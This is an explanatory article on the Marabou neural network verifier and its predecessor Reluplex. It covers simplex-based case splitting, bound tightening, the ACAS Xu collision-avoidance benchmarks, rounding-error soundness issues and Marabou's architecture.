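# The Marabou neural network verifier: its development from Reluplex to version 2.0

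## What questions do Reluplex and Marabou answer about a neural network?

Marabou is an open-source program for formally verifying neural networks. A user gives it a trained network and a property, for instance that a collision-avoidance controller never reports "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is close and on a collision course. Marabou tries to prove that the property holds for every input in a stated range, or to find an input that violates it. The program grew out of Reluplex, a prototype that five Stanford researchers published in 2017. Both programs turn the problem into a search for numbers that satisfy a set of constraints.

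These networks consist of layers of nodes. The first layer holds the inputs, the last holds the outputs, and the layers between them are called hidden layers. Each hidden node takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (its bias), and applies an activation function to the result. The most important activation function here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, x). A ReLU is active when it returns its input unchanged and inactive when it returns 0. The weights and biases are fixed after training, so a trained network is an ordinary, though very long, mathematical function. Nobody can tell how that function behaves over a whole region of inputs by reading thousands of weights.

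Running the network on many samples can expose a fault, but it cannot show that there are none. The inputs are real numbers, so even a narrow range contains infinitely many, and a very slight change of input sometimes changes a neural network's answer. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, count testing among the methods that cannot guarantee the absence of errors.

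A verification query consists of a network and constraints on its inputs and outputs. The solver looks for an input that meets all the constraints. To prove a property, the user writes a query that describes a violation of it. *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026), a tutorial by one of the program's developers, gives the example of an image classifier that should be robust to noise. The input constraints let every pixel of a given picture vary by up to a small amount, and the output constraints require some other class to score at least as high as the correct one. If such an altered picture exists, the query is satisfiable, and the solver answers SAT and returns the picture as a counterexample. If none exists, the answer is UNSAT, which is usually the result the user wants because it means the property holds.

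A verification method is sound if every definite answer it gives is correct, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that their algorithm is both. However, their program used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so they did not claim that its soundness was guaranteed. Even a complete method can take longer than anyone is prepared to wait, so in practice a run can end in a timeout instead of SAT or UNSAT.

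### A network small enough to solve by hand

Katz and colleagues explain their method on a network with one input x, two hidden nodes and one output y. The input reaches the first hidden node with weight 1 and the second with weight −1, all biases are 0, and the output adds up the two results:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose the query is whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 while x lies between 0 and 1. To write this down for a solver, give each ReLU two variables, one for the value before it (b) and one for the value after it (a). The network then becomes three linear equations and two ReLU constraints, and the query adds bounds on x and y:

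- b₁ = x
- b₂ = −x
- y = a₁ + a₂
- a₁ = ReLU(b₁)
- a₂ = ReLU(b₂)
- 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1

Try x = 0.5. The equations give b₁ = 0.5 and b₂ = −0.5. The first ReLU is active, so a₁ = 0.5; the second is inactive, so a₂ = 0. Hence y = 0.5, which is within its bounds. Every constraint holds and the answer is SAT, with x = 0.5 as the witness. (Katz and colleagues describe this network as returning its input unchanged. Strictly, the equations compute the absolute value of x, which is the same thing on this range.)

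A real query has the same form with hundreds or thousands of variables, and guessing no longer works.

### Simplex, cases and bounds

Without the two ReLU constraints, the problem is a set of linear constraints, which the simplex method can solve. Simplex keeps a value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may be out of bounds. At each step, the algorithm picks an out-of-bounds variable and moves it back within its bounds, rewriting the equations where necessary so that other variables change to compensate. This may push another variable out of bounds, which a later step must then fix. The algorithm stops when every variable is within its bounds, which gives a solution, or when a variable is out of bounds and no other variable has room to change in a way that would bring it back, which means there is no solution.

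No set of linear constraints describes ReLU exactly. If two points satisfy a set of linear constraints, so does every point on the line segment between them. The graph of ReLU contains (−1, 0) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint, (0, 0.5). On the tiny network, simplex alone could stop at x = 0, b₁ = 0, b₂ = 0, a₁ = 0.5, a₂ = 0 and y = 0.5. These values satisfy all the equations and bounds, but a₁ should be ReLU(b₁), which is 0. The worked example in *Reluplex* passes through this state before reaching the true solution.

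However, ReLU consists of two straight pieces. In the active case, b ≥ 0 and a = b; in the inactive case, b ≤ 0 and a = 0. Choosing a case leaves only linear constraints. Constraints that become linear once one of finitely many cases is chosen are called piecewise-linear, and taking the maximum of several numbers is another example. A case split solves the query separately for each case. The query is SAT if any case has a solution and UNSAT only if none has.

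The tiny network has two ReLUs, so there are four combinations of cases. With the first active and the second inactive, y equals x, and any value from 0.5 to 1 is a solution. The other three combinations force y to 0 and give no solution. With n ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ combinations, which for 300 ReLUs is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues report that this growth also occurs in practice when a solver simply enumerates the cases, and that enumeration is practical only for very small networks.

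Reluplex and Marabou are SMT solvers (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), programs that decide whether logical formulas over some theory, here the arithmetic of real numbers, can be satisfied. They try to split as little as possible, mainly by bound tightening, which means deducing narrower ranges for the variables. In the example, x lies between 0 and 1, so b₁ does too, and the first ReLU must be active. Likewise, b₂ lies between −1 and 0, so the second ReLU outputs 0. This settles both cases without a split and reduces the network to y = x.

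Bounds can also complete a proof. Suppose the query had required y to lie between 1.5 and 2. The ranges just derived give a₁ ≤ 1 and a₂ = 0, so y ≤ 1. This contradicts y ≥ 1.5, so the query is UNSAT for every real x between 0 and 1. In a large network, the first round of tightening rarely completes the proof, and the solver usually has to split on a ReLU. Each split adds a bound that may determine whether ReLUs in later layers are active or inactive.

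### How hard the problem is

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. It belongs, in other words, to a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance, and a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for all. Katz and colleagues argued this by translating a classic member of the class, 3-SAT, into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three true-or-false statements to hold. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can represent a clause:

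1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This equals 1 if at least one of the q's is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The query requires the results for all the clauses to add up to the number of clauses, so an input that meets the query is a solution of the formula.

The published proof had two gaps. Network inputs are real numbers, and the gadget meant to force each one close to 0 or 1 also allows 0.5. The argument that a proposed solution is quick to check relied on the unproven assumption that some solution can be written in reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange repaired both parts, so the claim stands. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. It is easier if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. The time needed then grows only polynomially with the rest of the query, because there is a fixed number of case combinations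 to try and each is a linear problem.

NP-completeness describes the worst case. Unless P = NP, any complete verifier will take impractically long on some queries. The size of the network alone does not determine whether an engineer's query is one of them; much depends on how many ReLUs the bounds fail to fix as active or inactive. Isac calls the exponential search tree "possibly unavoidable" and adds that optimizations can still bring an answer in reasonable time, a claim that only trials on actual networks can support.

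### The ACAS Xu networks

The networks on which Reluplex had its main trial, and which have served as a benchmark ever since, come from aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In the horizontal plane it chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, or a turn to the left or right at a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) rate. It bases the choice on seven quantities:

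- the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder)
- the angle at which the intruder lies
- the intruder's relative heading
- the speed of the aircraft itself
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The designers computed the best choice in advance and stored the results in a table. The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after they thinned it out by a factor of 180, it held 600 million numbers, scores for five advisories in each of 120 million situations, and needed over 2 GB. An ordinary computer can easily handle that, but aircraft computers must be certified, which is slow and expensive, and the developers wanted the system to run on hardware already in service. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) write in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that anything under 120 MB would have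 been small enough.

*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), by Julian, Lopez and colleagues from Stanford, Johns Hopkins and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, proposed a neural network trained to imitate the table. The network needed 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the space. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, it did slightly better than the table: the estimated probability of a near mid-air collision was about 1.3 in 10,000 with the network and 1.5 in 10,000 with the table. But the network was slow. The later paper reports that each advisory took fifty times as long as a table lookup, too long for a system that may have to track 30 intruders and advise every second.

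The remedy was to replace the one large network with 45 small ones, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Only one network has to run in any situation. Because those two quantities select the network, they are no longer inputs, and each network has only five inputs left. Its five outputs are the scores of the advisories. The versions that Katz and colleagues verified have six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, or 300 ReLUs per network, and all 45 networks together fit into less than 3 MB.

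Julian and colleagues acknowledge that simulating the networks in even millions of states does not guarantee correct behaviour in all the others, and they point to Reluplex as a possible remedy. Two of them, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, also co-wrote the Reluplex paper.

A proof about these networks applies only to the networks. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, issued its *Minimum Operational Performance Standard (MOPS) for ACAS Xu* in 2020, and the system still relies on certified tables, as Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) report in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. They compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 percent of states where the table's advisory was clear of conflict, but in only 57 to 70 percent of states where it was a turn. Several properties that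 Reluplex had proved for some of the networks failed on the tables. Part of that mismatch may arise because the original proofs did not cover all 45 networks for every property.

The queries described above also don't cover what happens once an aircraft starts to follow the advice. Each query concerns a single pass through a network, while a flight involves a long series of advisories, each of which changes the situation for the next. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) takes the aircraft's motion into account and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. The networks are still useful for comparing verifiers, but proving a property of one of them is far from proving that an aircraft following its advice is safe.

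### From Reluplex to Marabou 2.0

Reluplex appeared in 2017 as a proof of concept for ReLU networks, built on GLPK, an open-source solver for linear problems. Marabou followed in 2019. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes that first version as a from-scratch re-implementation of the Reluplex procedure with its own linear solver. The paper introduced version 2.0 in January 2024, by which time a different search procedure had become the default.

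## What was the 2017 Reluplex prototype, and what could it verify?

The Reluplex program consisted of the linear solver GLPK with two pieces of new code around it. GLPK stored the equations and the current values of the variables and carried out the simplex steps. Katz and colleagues modified it so that the rest of the program could deduce bounds from the equations as GLPK rewrote them. The Reluplex core directed the search. It determined when to call simplex, repaired ReLUs whose input and output did not match, and tightened bounds. A small SMT core managed the case splits, recording each choice and undoing any that led to a contradiction. Passing data between GLPK and the Reluplex core took time, which was one reason for the later rewrite.

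Katz and colleagues put the source code and their experiments online. The release included the modified copy of GLPK (version 4.60). Users had to compile this copy before the Reluplex core, according to the build instructions in oval-group's *PLNN verification*, the code for an early comparison by an outside group.

### Repairing before splitting

Reluplex can postpone deciding whether a ReLU is active, whereas a program that enumerates cases must decide before it can go on. In the meantime, Reluplex allows the ReLU's input and output to be mismatched. It first uses simplex to bring every variable within its bounds, then picks a mismatched ReLU and changes either its input or its output to match the other. On the tiny network solved by hand above, simplex could stop with b₁ = 0 and a₁ = 0.5. Reluplex then raises b₁ to 0.5. Now b₁ differs from x, which Reluplex detects because it writes each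 equation with a spare variable that must equal 0. Simplex repairs this by moving x to 0.5 and then b₂ to −0.5. Every constraint now holds, so Reluplex has found the answer without any splits.

Repairs can also repeat forever, since each one may violate another constraint. The program therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on a ReLU when its count reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. This limits splitting to the ReLUs that need repeated repair. It also guarantees that the search ends, provided that simplex uses a known rule to prevent cycling.

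Most of the remaining work is bound tightening. Each step of simplex is a pivot, which swaps the roles of two variables and updates the equations to match. After every pivot, the core tightens the bounds of one of the two variables, and every few thousand pivots it tightens bounds using all the equations. Linear solvers usually do this sparingly because it takes time, but here it saves enough splits to be worthwhile. Katz and colleagues often had to split on only about 10 percent of the ReLUs before the bounds settled the rest.

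If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current combination of cases is impossible. The program then works out which split caused the contradiction. If it has made eight nested splits and the conflict follows from the fifth, it can undo the last three at once, without trying their other cases.

The paper also describes a shortcut for ReLUs whose input can fall only slightly below 0. The solver may raise the input's lower bound to 0 and treat the ReLU as active. Any solution it then finds also solves the original query. If it finds none, the original query may still have a solution in the excluded range.

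### Rounding errors

SMT solvers normally calculate with exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors. But a query on a large network can take millions of pivots, and each one multiplies and divides fractions whose numerators and denominators may become very long. According to Katz and colleagues, exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic. They therefore used double-precision floating-point numbers and added safeguards against rounding errors.

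Reluplex tries to avoid pivots that divide by extremely small numbers. Every 5,000 pivots, it also puts the current values back into the original equations and adds up the mismatches. If the total exceeds 10⁻⁶, the program discards its current equations and rebuilds them from the original ones. Rebuilding takes far fewer pivots than the search did, so less error accumulates. Most experiments needed two rebuilds or fewer.

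None of this guarantees soundness, because the rebuilding also uses floating-point arithmetic and errors can affect the search between checks. For instance, the program might deduce a slightly too narrow range from a rounded equation and so rule out a real solution. Rebuilding the equations would not by itself widen that range. Katz and colleagues suggested replaying the solution in exact arithmetic or producing proofs that a separate program can check. Marabou's developers later took the second approach, using proof certificates.

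Outside users soon found wrong answers of both kinds. In *Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) ran Reluplex and three other methods on the same queries. When the answers disagreed, they checked the supposed counterexample by running the network on it. In a set of 500 queries on networks that predict whether two vehicles will collide, Reluplex returned UNSAT for three queries that do have counterexamples. Reluplex's own code confirmed that the counterexamples were valid, and its developers traced the errors to numerical instability.

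The other errors appeared on 81 artificial networks with random weights. Each network has two identical halves whose outputs cancel, leaving only a positive constant, so its output can never be negative. But Reluplex reported counterexamples for 17 of them, 16 of which had a constant of only 0.01. These networks are unlike anything an engineer would train, and a user can easily expose a false counterexample by running the network on it. The three false UNSAT answers are more serious because each certifies a property that does not hold, and a user with no other solver to compare against would have had no reason to doubt the result.

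### Comparison with general-purpose solvers

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with four general-purpose SMT solvers (CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat) and with Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer problems. They arbitrarily picked two of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and wrote eight simple queries, each to check whether a certain output can reach a given value. All eight are satisfiable. Each solver had four hours per query.

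| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |

Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to their use of exact arithmetic and their lack of built-in support for ReLUs, which meant that each ReLU had to be encoded as an if-then-else formula. Gurobi's logs show that it answered within a second when it could avoid case splitting and timed out whenever it couldn't.

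Part of Gurobi's trouble probably came from how they wrote the ReLUs. Their version uses a variable d that is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive, together with a very large constant M. Two of the constraints amount to:

- a ≤ M·d
- a ≤ b + M·(1 − d)

The first constraint forces a down to 0 when d = 0, and the second keeps a from exceeding b when d = 1. But a mixed-integer solver begins by letting d take any value between 0 and 1. If M is a million, d = 0.001 allows a to reach 1,000, even where b is negative. The constraints therefore barely limit a until the solver splits the problem into the cases d = 0 and d = 1.

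Bunel and colleagues also used Gurobi, but they calculated a suitable M for each ReLU from its bounds. Gurobi then solved all 500 vehicle-collision queries, and 93 of 188 ACAS Xu queries within two hours each. Reluplex solved 150 of those 188, so it was still well ahead on the ACAS Xu networks, though by less than in the first comparison. The eight original queries all had solutions, so they did not test the harder task of proving that a query has none.

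### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

In the main experiment, Reluplex checked networks for ten properties that a sensible collision-avoidance system might be expected to have. Some properties apply to nearly all the networks and others to a single one. The times and splits below are totals over the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

| | Property | Result | Seconds | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
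| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for clear of conflict stays below a fixed limit | holds on 41 networks, timeout on 4 | 394,517 | 1,522,384 |
| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict is never the worst choice | holds on 1, violated on 35 | 82,882 | 372,903 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | holds on 42 | 28,156 | 52,080 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the aircraft follows: never clear of conflict | holds on 42 | 12,475 | 23,940 |
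| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | holds on 1 | 19,355 | 58,914 |
| 6 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | holds on 1 | 180,288 | 548,496 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | timeout on 1 | – | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear of conflict or weak left again | violated on 1 | 40,102 | 116,697 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | holds on 1 | 99,634 | 227,002 |
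| 10 | Intruder far away after "strong left": clear of conflict | holds on 1 | 19,944 | 88,520 |

The answers took about ten days of computing in all, and the time per network varied widely. Property 4 covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about 3.5 degrees of straight ahead, and it took an average of five minutes per network. Property 6 covers distances from 12,000 to 62,000 feet, most directions and a wide range of speeds, and it took 50 hours on one network. Property 7 covers almost any encounter the network could face, and Reluplex never finished checking it.

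The 1.5 million splits for 41 networks are a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations that each network has in principle. The deepest chain of nested splits, averaged over the networks tested for each property, ranged from 21 to 69 of the 300 ReLUs.

The violations had different causes. Under property 2, the networks sometimes rated the clear-of-conflict advisory worst even though the intruder was far away and slow. Katz and colleagues explain that the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft already turning may be told to keep turning. They came to regard this as acceptable, so the fault lay in the property. The violation of property 8 revealed a fault in the network. On the input Reluplex found, its output differed from the lookup table it was meant to imitate. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the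 network.

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) found in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* that two of the 35 violations of property 2 that Reluplex reported were false. Rounding had led it to report counterexamples on two networks for which none exist, which would leave 33 violations.

Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input could alter the advisory. They took five arbitrary input points on one network and let every input value vary by up to δ, for five values of δ between 0.01 and 0.1. At one point, no change of up to 0.025 altered the advisory, but Reluplex found a counterexample at 0.05. At another, the advisory held for all five values of δ, though the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for δ = 0.1. They also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once, but succeeded only on small networks,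 because this requires two copies of the network in one query, which doubles the number of ReLUs.

### What the prototype could not handle

Reluplex supported ReLU and no other activation function. Users could sometimes work around this. Image classifiers often contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of a group of values, and Bunel and colleagues rewrote each maximum with ReLUs. If x₂ is never less than some known number l, then

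max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − l) + l

The second ReLU is always active, so the second and third terms add up to x₂. Larger groups need a chain of such pairs. The outside project *Leaky-Reluplex* changed the solver itself to support leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor (0.2 in the project's tests) instead of returning 0.

Reluplex also had no direct support for convolutional layers, the other main component of image classifiers, although these only compute weighted sums. *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies Reluplex only to the fully connected layers at the end of the network. If Reluplex finds a counterexample there, the program works backwards through the earlier layers to construct a matching image, and discards the counterexample if no image fits. For one picture of a handwritten 6, the final layers withstood changes of 0.2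 to their input values but could misclassify the digit as a 5 at 0.3. These figures do not show how much the picture itself can safely change.

Reluplex did not use the network's layer structure. Users translated a network into a query made up of equations, bounds and ReLU pairs, which did not record which layer each variable came from. The solver tightened bounds one equation at a time and could not propagate a range of inputs through the network from the first layer to the last.

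Each Reluplex query was a list of linear constraints that all had to hold together, but not every violation has this form. To prove that a network never advises clear of conflict, the user needs only one query, which checks whether clear of conflict can score better than all four other advisories. To prove that the network always advises clear of conflict, the user has to check whether any of the other four can beat it, so Katz and colleagues ran a separate query for each. Property 6 is harder to express because it excludes intruders roughly straight ahead, which leaves two separate ranges of angles.

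### Speed against rival tools

Faster methods for the ACAS Xu networks appeared within months. Bunel and colleagues proposed one that splits the range of inputs instead of the ReLUs and calculates bounds on the output for each part. It solved 157 of the 188 queries, while Reluplex solved 150. It averaged 128 seconds on false properties, compared with 2,078 for Reluplex, and 734 seconds on true ones, compared with 1,868. But these networks have only five inputs, which suits this method. On the artificial networks with cancelling halves, which have up to 25 inputs, it solved only 28 percent of the queries, while Reluplex solved 53 percent despite its false counterexamples.

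In 2018, Wang and colleagues introduced ReluVal, which also splits the input range. For each part, it computes bounds layer by layer, writing them as formulas in the inputs where possible to track how the values depend on one another. It rounds every bound outwards, so rounding can make a range too wide but never too narrow. Wang and colleagues also ran Reluplex on the same ten properties for comparison. On seven of them, it took 8 to 24 percent longer than Katz and colleagues had reported, which suggests that the original timings were sound.

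ReluVal completed all ten properties, including 1 and 7. On property 1, it needed about four hours for all 45 networks, while Reluplex ran for more than five days in total and still timed out on some of them. Wang and colleagues report an average speed-up of 200 times, but the two tools were about equally fast on property 2, while ReluVal was more than 4,700 times faster on property 6. Some of the advantage may come from ReluVal's ability to work on many parts of the input range in parallel.

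## Why was Reluplex replaced by a new program, Marabou, in 2019?

*The Marabou Framework for Verification and Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Huang and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons for dropping GLPK, the external solver that handled Reluplex's linear constraints. Passing problems to GLPK and reading back the results had slowed Reluplex down. A ready-made solver was also too inflexible, because its way of choosing values suited ordinary linear problems but not neural networks, and deducing bounds depended on information inside the solver. The Reluplex team therefore wrote their own simplex solver and built Marabou around it.

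Marabou also addressed other limits of the prototype. It supported the maximum function as well as ReLU, handled convolutional layers directly, used the order of the layers to tighten bounds, and could spread a query over several processors. It could also read networks saved by TensorFlow, a popular machine-learning library.

### Why GLPK did not fit

Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) argued in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* against treating SMT solvers as black boxes. They gave Reluplex as an example of the alternative, since it gained its speed by handling ReLU directly as a constraint instead of as a formula with two cases. But Reluplex still relied on a general-purpose solver for its linear steps.

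Katz, Huang and colleagues call the exchange of data with GLPK a limiting factor but do not say how much time it took. GLPK itself is not necessarily slow. A rival verifier, Planet, also used it, and Bunel and colleagues found that Planet took an average of 1.5 milliseconds per node of its search tree, compared with 0.3 seconds for Reluplex. However, Reluplex does much more work between splits than Planet, so data exchange can explain only part of the difference.

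The problem with GLPK's choice of values comes from how simplex works. At each step, simplex calculates some of the variables from the equations and sets the others freely. A standard solver usually puts each free variable at its lower or upper bound. Suppose a ReLU's input can lie anywhere between −5 and 5, and the rest of the network requires an output of 3. The input must then also be 3, which a standard solver is unlikely to choose because it is not at either bound.

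Simplex keeps rewriting its equations, and some versions give tighter bounds than others, so deduction depends on the solver's internal state. Suppose two nodes compute p = u + v and q = u − v, where u and v lie between 0 and 1, and the solver already has the bound q ≥ 0.5. The first equation gives only p ≤ 2, but adding the two gives p = 2u − q, and hence p ≤ 1.5. A program that can read the rewritten equations may therefore find bounds it would miss in the originals. The Reluplex team had already modified GLPK to expose its equations. With their own solver, they could decide what to store and when to use it.

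### The new simplex solver

Marabou's simplex solver combines three established techniques:

- **Revised simplex** leaves the original equations unchanged and stores a compact record of how the current version follows from them. At each step it calculates only the rows and columns it needs, instead of rewriting the whole table.
- **Steepest-edge selection** decides which variable to change. It compares how much progress each candidate would bring per unit of distance moved, counting the changes that follow in other variables.
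- **Harris' ratio test** decides how far that variable can move before another one reaches its bound. It allows a tiny overshoot, which often gives the solver a choice of pivots, so it can avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

Long runs of floating-point pivots had caused errors in Reluplex. Harris' test makes such errors less likely, but it does not guarantee correct answers.

### A common interface for ReLU and maximum

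Reluplex's search rules were written for ReLU. In Marabou, each type of piecewise-linear constraint has its own class, based on an abstract class called PiecewiseLinearConstraint. The abstract class lists the operations that every constraint type must provide. The rest of the program uses only those operations, so a developer can add a new type without rewriting the search.

The table shows how the four main operations work for the two types that Marabou supported in 2019.

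| Method | y = ReLU(x) | y = max(x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| satisfied | true for x = 3, y = 3; false for x = −5, y = 3 | false for x₁ = 2, x₂ = 4, y = 3 |
| getPossibleFixes | for x = −5, y = 3: set x to 3, or y to 0 | for x₁ = 2, x₂ = 4, y = 3: set y to 4, or x₂ to 3 |
| getCaseSplits | x ≥ 0 and y = x, or x ≤ 0 and y = 0 | x₁ ≥ x₂ and y = x₁, or x₂ ≥ x₁ and y = x₂ |
| getEntailedTightenings | x ≤ 5 and y ≤ 7 give y ≤ 5 | x₁ ≤ 2, x₂ ≤ 6 and y ≤ 9 give y ≤ 6 |

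The solver calls *satisfied* to check a constraint against the current values. If the check fails, *getPossibleFixes* lists changes that would repair it. Each repair is based on only one constraint, so changing x₂ from 4 to 3 may well violate an equation elsewhere.

If repairs keep failing, *getCaseSplits* returns a list of linear cases that together cover every possibility. In the 2019 version, choosing a case could add an equation such as y = x to the simplex problem. Wu and colleagues later rewrote the constraints so that choosing a case only changes bounds.

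The solver calls *getEntailedTightenings* when a variable's range has narrowed. New bounds can make a split unnecessary. For instance, if x₁ lies between 0 and 2 and x₂ lies between 3 and 6, x₂ is always larger, so the constraint y = max(x₁, x₂) becomes the linear equation y = x₂.

Marabou accepted only piecewise-linear functions because its guarantee of termination depends on them. Each such function has a finite number of cases, so the solver can make only finitely many splits. The sigmoid function, a smooth S-shaped curve, cannot be divided into finitely many straight pieces. In 2018, Kuper and colleagues were working on piecewise-linear approximations of such smooth functions for Reluplex. But a proof about an approximation applies to the original network only if the proof accounts for the approximation error.

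*An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) used the interface to add the sign function, which outputs only 1 or −1, as a new constraint class. This gave Marabou basic support for binarized networks, which it could not verify before. The design kept the central search general, but the project still had to extend the code that reads networks, the network-level reasoning and the code that divides queries.

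### The main loop

The part of Marabou that coordinates the search is called the engine. It runs through the following list and carries out the first step that applies, then starts again from the top:

1. If the solver has repaired a piecewise-linear constraint more than a set number of times, split on that constraint.
2. If the current case has become impossible, for instance because a lower bound exceeds an upper bound, undo a previous split and continue with another case. If there is no split to undo, return UNSAT.
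3. If a linear constraint is violated, carry out a simplex step.
4. If a piecewise-linear constraint is violated, try to repair it.
5. Return SAT, since every constraint now holds.

The engine also tightens bounds at various points during the search. The solver runs simplex first, so it repairs a ReLU only once the linear constraints hold.

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows how these steps work together. Let x now lie between −1 and 1, and suppose the query asks for a y between 1.5 and 2. No such y exists, because y is the absolute value of x. But simple bounds do not prove this: each ReLU can output up to 1, so their sum appears able to reach 2. As before, b₁ and b₂ are the inputs of the two ReLUs, and a₁ and a₂ are their outputs. A run might go like this:

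- Simplex finds values that meet all the linear constraints: x = 0, b₁ = b₂ = 0, a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0.5 and y = 1.5.
- The first ReLU has input 0 but output 1. A repair raises b₁ to 1, and simplex then moves x to 1 and b₂ to −1.
- The second ReLU now has input −1 but output 0.5. A repair lowers a₂ to 0, which makes y too small. Since a₁ cannot exceed 1, simplex has to raise a₂ to 0.5 again.
- After several failed repairs, the solver splits on the second ReLU. In the inactive case, a₂ = 0 and so y ≤ 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5.
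- The solver undoes that choice and tries the active case. Here b₂ ≥ 0, so x ≤ 0 and the first ReLU outputs 0. Again y ≤ 1, and with no cases left the answer is UNSAT.

A single split is enough, although the two ReLUs have four combinations of cases.

The best number of repairs to allow before a split varies between networks. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of Marabou that normally allowed 20. Wu and colleagues tested different settings on a sample of queries and reduced the limit to 1 for networks with ten inputs or fewer. So the solver did better on the ACAS Xu networks with almost no repairs, even though repairs were the feature that had distinguished Reluplex from programs that enumerate cases.

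### Bounds based on the network's layers

Unlike Reluplex, Marabou stores the layout of the network. It uses the layout for symbolic bound tightening, a technique from ReluVal that expresses a node's bounds as linear functions of the network's inputs instead of as plain numbers.

An example from Wang and colleagues shows the difference. A network has two inputs, x₁ between 4 and 6 and x₂ between 1 and 5. Its hidden nodes compute 2x₁ + 3x₂ and x₁ + x₂. Both values are always positive, so both ReLUs are active. The output is the first value minus the second.

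With numerical ranges alone, the hidden nodes lie between 11 and 27 and between 5 and 11, so the output lies between 0 and 22. The output cannot reach 22, because the first node is at its maximum when x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 5, while the second is at its minimum when x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1. Subtracting the second node's formula from the first's gives x₁ + 2x₂, which lies between 6 and 16. This narrower range is enough to prove a property that the numerical ranges cannot, such as that the output stays below 20.

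Tighter ranges can also avoid splits in later layers. Suppose the next node subtracts 5 from this result and applies a ReLU. The numerical ranges put the ReLU's input between −5 and 17, so it could be active or inactive. The formula puts the input between 1 and 11, so the ReLU must be active.

The technique becomes less exact when a ReLU's input may be positive or negative, because no single linear formula describes its output. ReluVal then uses numerical bounds, which don't track how the output depends on the network's inputs. Even so, Wang and colleagues report that symbolic formulas reduced the error in the output bounds by about 86 percent compared with numerical ranges alone.

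ReluVal combines these bounds with splits of the input range and uses no linear solver. Marabou instead runs symbolic tightening during its simplex-based search. Each round of tightening starts from the latest bounds and the ReLUs already fixed, and the search then uses any new bounds. A case split can thus lead to tighter bounds, which may fix other ReLUs.

### Divide and conquer

Marabou can also split a query by dividing its input ranges. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues give the example of an input between −2 and 1. Halving this range produces one query for values from −2 to −0.5 and another for values from −0.5 to 1, with the other inputs unchanged. Each query covers a smaller region, where bound tightening is more effective, although neither fixes a ReLU directly.

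In the divide-and-conquer mode, the solver keeps a queue of queries, each with a time limit, starting with the original query. If a query is SAT, the original query is SAT too, and the search ends. If it is UNSAT, the solver goes on to the next. If time runs out, the solver divides the query into smaller ones, gives each a longer limit and adds them to the queue. When the queue is empty, the solver has ruled out every part of the original region, so the answer is UNSAT.

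The 2019 evaluation started with a time limit of 5 seconds. Each query that timed out was split into four new queries with 1.5 times the previous limit, so the limit rose to 7.5 seconds after the first split and 11.25 seconds after the second. As a result, only hard regions were divided further and given more time.

Different processors can work on separate queries at once. The mode can also help on a single processor, because several small queries sometimes take less total time than one large query.

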